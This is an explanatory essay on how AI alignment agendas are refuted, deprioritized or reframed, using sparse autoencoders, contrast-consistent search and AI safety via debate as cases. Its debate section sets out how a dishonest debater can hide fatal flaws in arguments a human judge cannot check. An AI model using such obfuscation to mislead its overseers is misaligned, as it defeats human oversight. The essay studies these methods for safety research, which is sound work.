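# How research agendas lose favor: refutation, deprioritization and reframing in AI alignment

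## What a research agenda is and the ways it can lose standing

A research agenda is a program of work with a goal, some claims about the world, a set of methods, and a bet that the results will justify the effort. In AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, an agenda can go from exciting to unfashionable in two or three years. This can happen through refutation, when someone shows that a central claim is false; deprioritization, when researchers decide that their effort would do more good elsewhere; or reframing, when they change what the agenda is for. These look much the same from a distance because in each case fewer papers come out, people move to other projects, and newcomers hear that the idea did not work.

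The ways an agenda can lose standing can be hard to tell apart, as a case from mechanistic interpretability shows. This field studies how neural networks compute their outputs by examining their internal parts. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was cutting back its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry stands for one concept. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who wrote the announcement, had worked hard on SAEs, as had much of the field. When they compared SAEs with a far simpler tool for spotting harmful requests, the simpler tool did better.

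Parts of the announcement fit each of the three categories of refutation, deprioritization and reframing. Smith and colleagues think it is clear that current SAEs fall far short of capturing a canonical set of true concepts inside a model, and they are unsure that such a set exists. This is a judgment about a claim, whereas their decision to begin "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" is a choice about effort. They also suggest that people who take a pragmatic view of SAEs might accept lower quality in return for cheaper training, which would give the method a more modest purpose. They state that they do not consider SAEs useless. Deciding how to classify the announcement requires some knowledge of the method.

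### What sparse autoencoders and linear probes do

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, one layer after another. Many early interpretability researchers studied the network one neuron at a time, hoping that each neuron would stand for something recognizable. But they found neurons that respond to several kinds of thing at once, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recounts. Attention heads, another component of language models, have the same problem.

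One popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons because each concept corresponds to a direction (a particular mix of neurons) and the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

In a toy network with two neurons and three concepts, cooking has the direction (1, 0), French has (0, 1), and law has (0.6, 0.8). A passage about law that activates the law direction with strength 5 produces the activations (3, 4). Someone who read the neurons one by one would see cooking at strength 3, French at strength 4, and no law.

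An SAE tries to undo this. Its encoder takes in the activations and computes a strength for each entry in the dictionary; researchers call these entries latents. Its decoder multiplies each latent's strength by that latent's direction and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction of the original activations. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together so as to lower a loss with two terms:

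loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the latents' strengths

The squared error is small when the reconstruction is close. The sum is small when few latents are active, or when they are only weakly active, and λ sets how much this sparsity counts. Suppose training has already found the three correct directions and λ is 0.1. Cooking at 3 plus French at 4 reconstructs (3, 4) perfectly, with a loss of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Law at 5 also reconstructs it perfectly, with a loss of 0.5. Law at 4.95 does slightly better, because the reconstruction is (2.97, 3.96), which gives a squared error of 0.0025, a penalty of 0.495 and a total loss of 0.4975. The lowest-loss answer therefore uses the right concept but slightly understates its strength. A real SAE has thousands of latents, and its encoder computes their strengths in one pass instead of comparing candidates. Some designs use a different sparsity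 rule, such as keeping only the few strongest latents.

In the same toy example, a French cookbook with cooking at 3 and French at 4 also produces (3, 4). The lowest-loss answer is again law, which is wrong. The penalty builds in the assumption that few concepts are active at once, and when that is false, the SAE can identify a concept that is not present.

Nothing in the loss refers to meaning, either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether the autoencoders recover the true features, using synthetic data for which those features were known in advance. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of them, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, which is a large part of why Smith and colleagues tested whether the dictionary helped with practical tasks instead.

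The simpler tool in their comparison was a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. Somebody has to choose a property and collect examples with and without it, and training then finds the weights. In the toy, suppose the examples are a law passage at (3, 4), a recipe at (5, 0) and some French prose at (0, 5). The rule "add the two numbers and subtract 6" gives 1, −1 and −1, so a positive score means law. (No probe could separate the law passage from the French cookbook, since their activations are identical.)

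A probe takes little compute to train, but it detects only the property that researchers labeled. An SAE learns without labels, so it might find concepts nobody was looking for. Researchers can also combine the two by training a probe on a handful of SAE latents instead of on the raw activations. Smith and colleagues expected this sparse probe to pick up fewer accidental correlations than one trained on raw activations, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts, but it did worse. Kantamneni and Engels (2025), working in parallel at MIT, likewise found that baselines, the simpler existing methods a new method must beat to be worth using, could match what SAEs had seemed to offer.

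### The parts of an agenda

Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior or achieve some other practical end. This definition covers goals that range from ambitious to pragmatic. The most ambitious is to reverse-engineer a network almost completely by breaking it into parts, working out what each part does, and checking the descriptions. SAEs are a method for the first step. The most pragmatic is to understand a network partially, but well enough for a concrete safety task, such as finding out why a model behaved strangely or whether it is deceiving its overseers. A method could serve the pragmatic goal well even if it had no chance of achieving the ambitious one.

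An agenda's **core claims** are the ones its researchers cannot give up without moving to a different agenda. A member of the DeepMind team set out the original hopes for SAEs in an exchange on X that Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, later reposted. SAEs would find concepts that nobody had thought to look for, represent them crisply, and ideally break a model's activations down completely. These hopes differ greatly in strength, and SAE researchers never all held the same ones. Marks came to think that many of his colleagues had valued SAEs as a step toward "enumerative safety", a plan that needs an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes. He had treated SAEs as a fancy way of clustering activations, with some connection to the model's mechanisms. If complete decomposition proves impossible, those colleagues have lost a core claim and Marks has lost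 very little, though all of them would have said they were working on SAEs.

To derive a prediction from a core claim, researchers also need auxiliary assumptions. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos drew a similar division between the "hard core" of a research program and a "protective belt" of assumptions that scientists can revise when a prediction fails. In the DeepMind comparison, one auxiliary assumption was that a classifier based on a few meaningful concepts generalizes better than one based on everything. Marks thinks this could be false even if SAEs were perfect, and that the experiment is therefore weaker evidence about SAEs than it seems. Smith and colleagues partly allow for this, writing that perhaps the model has no basic concept of harmful intent, the SAE is working as intended, and the probe succeeds by mixing many other concepts. They still count the result against SAEs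 as a practical tool, whatever the explanation.

Methods are the easiest part of a research agenda to replace. When the team's first results disappointed, it retrained its SAEs on chat data, which closed about half the gap to the linear probes. Smith and colleagues also single out Matryoshka SAEs, a fairly small change to the loss that seems to have made substantial progress on a known defect called feature absorption. This defect occurs when the latent for a general concept fails to fire because a more specific latent has taken over some of its cases. A bad result for one version of a method is weak evidence about the next version. One participant in the exchange on X says "interpreter models" instead of "SAEs", to keep attention on the goal rather than the technique.

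An agenda can also lose standing when its expected benefits no longer justify the investment in it. Smith and colleagues argue that the field's large investment in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) made most sense while SAEs looked capable of transforming the rest of interpretability. Once that seemed unlikely, they judged the investment too large, even though SAEs might still be useful for debugging.

The return also depends on how good competing methods are, so it can fall even when the agenda's own methods work as well as before. Marks lists several tasks on which SAE methods had seemed the best available until someone tried a simpler approach. Semantic search did well in an exercise where investigators audit a model for a hidden problem, linear probes could find spurious correlations in a dataset, and deleting gendered words worked well in a task about removing gender bias from a classifier.

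### Refutation, deprioritization and reframing compared

Refuting a claim made by a research agenda requires evidence or proof good enough to conclude that the claim is false, so the claim must be definite enough to be false. For example, evidence could refute the claim that "SAE latents form a complete set of the concepts this model uses", whereas "SAEs are promising" is too vague for any particular result to contradict.

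Deprioritizing an agenda means giving it less time, money and computing power. People can have excellent reasons to prefer another use of their effort even if every claim of the agenda remains open or is true. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) revives an old worry of this kind, that a science might stall because its instruments have reached their limits while much remains to be discovered. According to the paper, this state between progress and failure can now last longer than a scientist's career in fundamental physics. A young physicist might sensibly choose another field without believing that anyone had refuted the theories in this one.

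Reframing changes an agenda's goal, or what counts as success. For example, researchers reframe work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) when they stop asking whether SAEs reveal a model's true concepts and start asking whether SAEs help them debug it, though they may keep using the same code.

| Outcome | What it is about | What kind of reason supports it | Reopening condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation | A stated claim about the world | Evidence or proof that the claim is false | Someone finds an error in the evidence or proof, or in an assumption that linked the test to the claim |
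| Deprioritization | A choice about where effort goes | A comparison of likely costs and benefits with those of other work | Costs fall, prospects improve, or the alternatives disappoint |
| Reframing | The goal, or the standard of success | An argument that another goal is more valuable or more reachable | The old goal comes within reach, or the new one turns out not to serve the purpose behind it |

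The last column matters most because it shows what to watch for. People who stopped because the work was too expensive should check again whenever the price changes, but they have no reason to check back every year if they believe a sound refutation defeated the claim. Smith and colleagues name changes to watch for, saying they could imagine returning to SAEs if they saw a particularly important and tractable direction, or if there were significant progress on the core problems.

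A decision can be reversed without new evidence on the disputed claim, as happened with saccharin. Vallverdú (2005), in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*, describes how several European governments banned the sweetener around the turn of the twentieth century. They said it harmed digestion, though state sugar monopolies also stood to lose revenue. When sugar ran short during both world wars, every European government that had banned saccharin allowed it again. Bans returned between the wars. Nothing in Vallverdú's account suggests that the toxicology changed along with the sugar supply. These decisions were about using a product, not researching one, but it would still have been a mistake to read the wartime permits as a finding that saccharin was safe.

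These outcomes can also occur together. Refuting a core claim usually gives people a reason to move their effort elsewhere, and it may push them toward a more modest goal. But a team's decision to move on doesn't show that its agenda was refuted. An outsider can conclude little more than that the team expects more from something else. Even the team may not know which of an agenda's problems are permanent. Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to distinguish fundamental problems with SAEs from fixable ones.

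### Older accounts of how controversies end

Philosophers and sociologists were classifying how scientific disputes end decades before anyone trained an SAE. In their 1987 volume *Scientific controversies*, Engelhardt and Caplan gathered contributors from the sciences and humanities to sketch a theory of such disputes and how they close. The volume came out of a US project that ran from 1978 to 1982 and involved more than thirty scholars.

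The philosopher Ernan McMullin, as summarized by Vallverdú, distinguishes three ways a dispute can end. *Resolution* comes from epistemic factors, such as evidence and argument. *Closure*, in McMullin's narrower use of the word, comes from outside factors such as politics or ethics; a new law, for example, may end a dispute that experiments have not settled. *Abandonment* happens when the participants forget the matter or die. Vallverdú's example is the dispute between the anatomists Cajal and Golgi.

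Tom Beauchamp's chapter takes up the word closure itself. Ordinary usage, Beauchamp (1987), in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, points out, does not separate an ending that finally resolves a controversy from one that stops short of resolution or truth. He therefore distinguishes five senses, and in all of them closure is an outcome and not a process. In Vallverdú's summary, the five are:

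- sound argument closure, where a decisive argument settles the matter;
- consensus closure, where the participants accept some results as sufficient, though no argument is final;
- procedural closure, where the controversy ends once people have followed a procedure that they designed for ending it;
- natural death closure, where people drift away to newer problems and leave the old one unsolved;
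- negotiation closure, where the parties strike a deal that suits their interests, scientific and social.

Refutation most resembles McMullin's resolution and Beauchamp's sound argument closure, but it is narrower than either, because evidence can also end a dispute by showing that the contested claim is true. Deprioritization, like abandonment and natural death, leaves the question unanswered. But a natural death, as Vallverdú describes it, needs no decision, whereas the DeepMind team made one, gave its reasons and named what would change its mind. Some of those reasons were experimental results and others were judgments about what is worth doing, so the decision combined the epistemic and other factors that McMullin distinguishes. Deprioritization is closer to closure as described by Allan Mazur, a sociologist whom Vallverdú also discusses. Mazur counts a public controversy as closed once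 there is a settled political position, whether or not scientists have an answer. A laboratory's staffing plan can close a question in a similar way for the people who work there.

Neither list treats reframing as a separate category, though Vallverdú finds it in the work of the sociologist Wiebe Bijker, who describes closure by redefining the problem.

The remaining senses concern how a group stops arguing, and they can accompany any of the outcomes in the table. If a laboratory dropped a method because it had agreed in advance to do so if the method failed a given benchmark, the ending would be procedural. Whether the failure also refuted anything would depend on what the benchmark measured. Vallverdú adds another variant, mimetic closure, in which one body adopts another's conclusion without checking it. After the United States banned the sweetener cyclamate in 1969, the Swedish and Finnish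 authorities took 72 hours to prepare to follow, without running tests of their own. An interpretability group that dropped SAEs only because DeepMind had done so would be doing much the same thing.

All these schemes apply only to controversies. McMullin counts a public disagreement as a scientific controversy only when substantial parts of the scientific community see merit on both sides. An agenda can lose favor without anyone arguing against it, for example when its supporters retire, a cheaper tool appears, or students pick other topics. The SAE announcement drew argument from Marks and others, but the team did not need an opponent to reallocate its time. A dispute can also continue for years after most experts accept that a claim has been refuted.

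Observers can disagree about how a real controversy ended. Brian Martin and Evelleen Richards, in a 1995 survey of how social scientists study such disputes, use the example of vitamin C and cancer. The chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron claimed that ten grams or more of the vitamin a day could control or ease the disease. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic ran two randomized trials, in 1979 and 1985, and both were negative. Martin and Richards describe the episode several times, each in the style of a different school, without endorsing any of them. In the positivist version, the trials refuted the claim, and the only thing left to explain is why Pauling persisted. In the constructivist version, the Mayo researchers designed the trials around their own view of how a cancer drug should work and disregarded Pauling and Cameron's methods. Nobody disproved Pauling's specific claims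 in this version, and the dispute ended because he lost his professional platform and further trials did not go ahead. The trial results are the same in both versions, but the versions differ on whether the trials tested what Pauling and Cameron had claimed.

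## Refutation: showing that a central claim is false

Almost any experiment that seems to refute a claim can be doubted in the same way as the vitamin C trials. Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about how to handle such doubts, and their answers help interpret two results in AI alignment that looked like refutations when they came out. One concerned a method for finding out what a language model believes, and the other a plan for supervising AI systems by having them debate each other.

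### Falsification and the Duhem–Quine problem

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would prove it wrong. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains, the theories worth keeping are risky ones that have so far survived serious attempts to refute them. Refutation has a simple logical form, which logicians call modus tollens:

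1. If the claim is true, then O will happen.
2. O does not happen.
3. Therefore the claim is false.

If both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. A successful prediction proves much less, because another claim could also have predicted O.

But the first premise is rarely true as it stands. Newton's laws of motion and gravity do not, by themselves, predict anything about the night sky. An astronomer has to add the positions, masses and speeds of the planets, and assume that no unknown body is pulling on them. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that theories in general predict observations only when combined with additional information and assumptions like these. The philosopher W. V. Quine later defended a stronger claim, that people can keep any statement if they are willing to change enough of their other beliefs. The first premise should therefore read "if the claim and all the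 auxiliary assumptions are true, then O will happen". If O fails to happen, the claim or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone does not show which.

When observations have conflicted with a theory, astronomers have guessed both rightly and wrongly about whether the theory was at fault. If the earth circles the sun, the nearest stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year. For almost three centuries after Copernicus published his theory in 1543, nobody could see this happen. His followers could say that their instruments weren't good enough, and they were right, since astronomers finally detected the shift in 1838. Later astronomers found that Mercury's closest point to the sun drifts in a way that Newton's laws rule out, unless some other large body is pulling on the planet. Those who trusted Newton had to suppose that such a body existed, but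 it didn't, and Einstein's theory replaced Newton's. Before the outcomes were known, the two defenses would have looked much alike.

Lakatos made this behavior part of his account of good science. When a prediction fails, scientists change the protective belt and keep the hard core, which they have decided in advance not to give up. So no single experiment can end a program at once. Lakatos thought astronomers were right to stay with Newton through decades of trouble with Mercury, even though Newton turned out to be wrong. He held that all theories are "born refuted and die refuted" because they all have unexplained anomalies. But he set a limit to this patience, calling a program "degenerating" if its supporters keep patching it without successfully predicting anything new.

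This also fairly describes how alignment researchers behave, but it can be used to excuse too much. After a bad result, someone can nearly always blame the prompt, the dataset, the size of the model, or the layer the activations came from. Some of these excuses are valid, and to tell which, it helps to ask how much of the result the auxiliary assumption can reasonably explain.

### How much a failed test should count

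Probability gives a rough answer. Let H be the claim and A the auxiliary assumption that the test suits it. Suppose a researcher starts out undecided about H, with a probability of 0.5, and thinks that A is no more or less likely if H is true. If H and A both hold, the test fails with probability 0.1. If H holds but A doesn't, it fails with probability 0.8. If H is false, it fails with probability 0.9. The chance of a failure if H is true is then

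P(failure | H) = 0.1 × P(A) + 0.8 × (1 − P(A))

and by Bayes' theorem the probability of H after a failure is

P(H | failure) = 0.5 × P(failure | H) / [0.5 × P(failure | H) + 0.5 × 0.9]

The result depends heavily on how much the researcher trusted the test.

| P(A) before the test | P(failure given H) | P(H) after a failure | P(A) after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.135 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
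| 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Two people can agree about every number except P(A), watch the same experiment, and come away with probabilities of 0.13 and 0.40 for H without either making a mistake in reasoning. Their initial confidence in H also matters. A researcher who was 90% sure of H and 95% sure of the test would still think H slightly more likely than not after the failure, at 0.57. This partly vindicates Lakatos on the stubbornness of scientists, but holding on to H means trusting the test less. Someone who began with P(A) at 0.7 and insists on keeping H must now think there is only a 23% chance that the test was sound.

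The example also suggests that, for a refutation to be convincing, researchers have to state the claim before the test, and precisely enough that some possible result would contradict it. If supporters can reinterpret H afterward so that a failure is as likely with H as without it, the probability of H stays at 0.5. Researchers also need a reason to trust the auxiliary assumptions that doesn't come from the disputed test, because such a reason moves a case from the bottom row of the table to the top.

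Repeating the experiment helps much less than varying it. If P(A) is again 0.7 and three tests that rely on unrelated auxiliary assumptions all fail, the probability of H drops to 0.04. If the tests share one assumption, so that they are all sound or all unsound, even ten failures in a row leave it at 0.08. A variation is fair if the claim's supporters would have agreed beforehand that it made no difference to their prediction. If the prediction fails under several fair variations, the failure is hard to blame on any one detail of the setup.

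A mathematical proof can replace repeated failures as grounds for rejecting a claim, because a correct proof rules out the statement it contradicts. But proofs can contain errors, and the formal statement a proof addresses may not match what the researchers had been claiming. Both problems come up in the alignment cases.

### Contrast-consistent search

Language models sometimes produce false text, for example by imitating common human mistakes, even though their activations contain the right answer. A linear probe can often recover the answer, but training one requires labeled examples, which people can't provide for questions they can't answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that doesn't need labels.

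Their argument starts from the fact that if a statement is true, its negation is false. They wrote that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy" this property. If so, searching the activations for something with this property should find what the model represents as true.

CCS begins with a list of yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" Researchers write out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", run both versions through the model, and record the activations. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word. Then they train a linear probe to assign each version a probability of being true. For one question, with probabilities p(yes) and p(no), the loss is

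loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, which the second term discourages. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss is lowest, at zero, when a probe assigns 1 to one version and 0 to the other. The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two readings.

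Burns and colleagues tried CCS on six models and ten datasets. Without the one model that had trained on most of those datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers corrected for bias toward one label. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt cut the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. These results were encouraging for a method that used no labels, but Burns and colleagues noted that they had not tried it on a model that was actively lying.

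*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) disputed the inference from logical structure to truth. Suppose a probe gives p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when a question contains an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so the CCS loss is zero. The probe gets the best possible score even though it contains information only about letter counts. The same construction works for every binary property of a question.

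A further theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Start with any probe and any way of sorting the questions into two groups. Wherever the probe disagrees with the sorting, replace each of its two probabilities with one minus that probability. The new probe matches the sorting exactly, and its loss is the same as before. (For this to hold, Farquhar and colleagues first had to correct a slight bias toward low probabilities in the original loss.)

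These theorems prove that useless probes with excellent scores exist. Farquhar and colleagues are explicit that this doesn't mean training will find one, or that a linear probe is flexible enough to count letters. The proof therefore removes the stated reason for expecting CCS to find knowledge, but CCS might still find it for some other reason, which had to be tested by experiment.

In the simplest experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing movie reviews, then trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, 50%. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, also assigned at random, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's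 sentiment.

A subtler version of the test left Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to name the topic of a text, and worked examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except on texts about companies, which she got wrong on purpose because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies, though they did well on other topics. Two simpler methods that also work without labels mostly kept their accuracy in this test.

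One of those methods was principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the direction along which the data vary most. PCA makes no use of logical consistency when applied to the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations, yet Farquhar and colleagues found that it tended to agree with CCS on individual questions. Burns and colleagues had already reported that PCA was almost as accurate as CCS, at 70.1%, and had taken this as a sign that truth is prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues took it as a sign that the consistency condition contributed very little. Both readings could be correct, because in a clean dataset truth may well be the most prominent difference within a pair, and either method will then find it. If something else is more prominent, either method may find that instead.

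This case does well by the standards above. Burns and colleagues had published the claim a year before the test. The auxiliary assumption that most needed checking was that the activations still contained the right answer after the prompts changed, since otherwise CCS could hardly have found it. Farquhar and colleagues trained a probe with labels on the same data, and it worked well in all their experiments. They also varied the datasets and used two other models, often with similar results. In one of these models, though, the Alice effect was less clear unless the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

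Farquhar and colleagues conceded that real datasets don't end in "Banana" or "Shed", so a defender could still object to their tests. More realistic tests have since been run. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and a range of newer methods on Llama 3.1 models. When the task was to identify correct solutions to math problems, adding a note that a character agreed with one solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Odd punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They also tested the methods on unaltered political statements. With a prompt about whether each statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods, including CCS, tracked the statement's political leaning more closely than its truth. Unexpectedly,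 training CCS only on wrong solutions did not hurt its performance.

Farquhar and colleagues were right to say that they "refute" the claims behind CCS. They proved that many other features share the consistency structure of truth, and their experiments showed that CCS does not reliably find what a model knows. The accuracy figures that Burns and colleagues reported in 2022 still stand for the datasets they used, and so does the wider goal of getting at a model's knowledge without labels. Farquhar and colleagues only conjectured that later methods with this goal will run into similar trouble, because a language model probably also represents what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and those beliefs are consistent too. Burns had suggested that there would be few enough of these truth-like features to list them all and pick out the one that represents the model's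 own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues disagreed, but their experiments did not test this.

Some researchers tried to repair the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identified a hidden assumption in CCS, that knowledge becomes the most prominent feature once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. It proposed clustering the activations and normalizing each cluster separately to weaken other prominent features. Canavan and colleagues tried this on some of their tests and saw no reason to change their conclusions. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) accepts that every binary variable should satisfy the consistency condition, and adds that training a CCS probe does not reliably reach a good solution on every dataset.

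Others left CCS because they had a better method. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that labels a whole dataset at once, looking for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. It beat CCS by 77% to 67% on math problems, by 90.9% to 63% on questions about common misconceptions, and by 68% to 53% on a third benchmark. A researcher could switch because of these results without having read the theorems, which would be deprioritization rather than refutation.

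By 2026 CCS served mostly as a baseline for newer methods. *MechELK* (2026), which pursues the same goal by other means, uses it this way, though *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still builds on it. Researchers are still pursuing the goal, but nobody has reached it. Canavan and colleagues found that no method, including the newer ones, was reliable on any of their three kinds of challenge. They worry most that these methods will fail unnoticed, since people would want to use them where there are no labels to check the results against.

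### AI safety via debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue over an answer while a human judges who wins. Suppose one AI has written a large program and the other says a particular function is faulty. They trace the function step by step until they disagree about something small, such as which version of a library is installed. The judge can look that up without having to understand the whole program.

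The proposal came with a theorem that a judge who can do only a modest amount of computing can, through debate, get correct answers to any problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, so it goes far beyond what the judge could work out alone. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which nobody expected of real AI systems. The hope was that debaters with limited power could still find the weak point of a huge argument, so that debate could verify any knowledge for which a humanly understandable argument exists.

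*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The researchers had to revise the rules considerably. Dishonest debaters were evasive, so the researchers introduced a fixed format of claims and objections. Dishonest debaters also made vague statements and decided later what they had meant, so the researchers let opponents question a copy of the debater that had no knowledge of the later rounds. In Lakatos's terms, these revisions changed the protective belt but not the central hope.

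Then the team found a problem it could not fix. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that the honest debater could not locate. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but there is no known fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims: RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but can't tell which without factoring the number. Splitting each claim into smaller ranges doesn't help the honest debater, and almost every range the judge might check contains no factor.

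They doubted that this particular trick would fool anyone in a real debate, but they also gave a general recipe for constructing similar arguments. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that otherwise has about an even chance of being true. Of ten such subclaims, about five are likely to be false, and the debater can use all ten as premises without knowing which ones are false. The team constructed such arguments for every physics question it had been studying. Barnes and Christiano said they had no fix.

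Irving and others had pointed out years before that good play might be computationally out of reach in some debates. The new finding was that people could regularly create this situation in ordinary language, in a way that was hard to tell from honest argument. Barnes and Christiano now thought the original hope was too optimistic. Debate could support a conclusion only if the argument was small enough to search for flaws, or "robust enough that it is correct unless it has many flaws". They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument.

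This refutation is weaker than the CCS case in one way, because Barnes and Christiano did not prove that every protocol must fail. They wrote only that they could see no way to separate the dishonest arguments from the honest ones. Their debaters were also people standing in for AI systems, but this matters less than it might seem, since the RSA example works against any debater who can't factor large numbers, however skilled. They had good grounds to reject the claim that debaters with limited computing power, under the existing rules, could verify any knowledge that has a humanly understandable argument behind it. This does not contradict the PSPACE theorem, which never covered such debaters.

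The first substantial repair, in 2024, was "doubly-efficient debate", which avoided the problem by giving up the step-by-step narrowing. The debaters must instead write out the complete argument in a form that people could check. In the software example, they would have to document every piece of the code. This works for debaters with limited power, but it loses much of what had made debate attractive.

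*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brought the narrowing back under different rules. One debater, Alice, breaks her answer into subclaims. The other, Bob, no longer has to find the false one and only estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. Suppose exactly one of her ten subclaims is false, neither of them knows which, and Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw from both of them.

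This protection also makes it harder for honest debaters to win, because Bob can assign low probabilities to the steps of a correct argument too. To be sure of winning, an honest Alice needs a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Suppose the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning it would take errors in a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion instead requires each of 100 steps to be correct, ρ is 100, and small doubts about the steps add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The protocol rejects a correct argument that has no stable form. The computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, so that number has to stay small.

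The main theorem in an earlier preprint of the paper was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities where it needed the overall probability of each subclaim. Three researchers found and repaired the error, and they are now among the paper's authors. For a time, the evidence that the 2020 problem had a solution included a false theorem, which shows that treating a proof as decisive means assuming somebody has checked it.

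The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then found a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice states an answer to each of her subclaims. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument. Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support her. If most of the papers actually don't, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, and a random pick among them finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. If she claims that only 50 of the 99 support her, a single false claim could change the result, so Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive.

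In general, Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ at each level, so one debate over d levels exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With three levels, 99 subclaims per level and ρ equal to 4, checking every final subclaim would take about 970,000 human judgments. One debate takes a single judgment and has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false answer, so about 190 debates would be enough to expose one with 95% probability. Honesty is the best strategy on each question under this protocol, whatever the opponent does, whereas the prover-estimator version guaranteed good results on average over many questions.

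Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can use people's verdicts but no knowledge of how they reach them. All earlier theoretical work on debate had treated human judgment that way. This result comes closer to refuting the original hope than anything in 2020 did, but Li and colleagues point out possible ways around it. A protocol might exploit the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, or make some assumption about the structure of human judgment. They think it implausible that the black box could be opened completely, since that would be like reading the code of a person's mind.

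The later protocols leave Barnes and Christiano's finding intact. The arguments these protocols can verify efficiently are close to the ones that Barnes and Christiano had already marked as safe, those that stay correct unless they contain many flaws. The theorists added an exact definition of that class, protocols proven to work on it, and a proof that going further will take a new idea. A narrower claim has replaced the unrestricted one of 2018. How much this narrowing matters depends on how many important arguments are stable, an empirical question that the theorems don't settle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect arguments to be stable where many pieces of uncertain evidence support a conclusion, as in much of science and law. Long chains of deduction are less likely to be stable.

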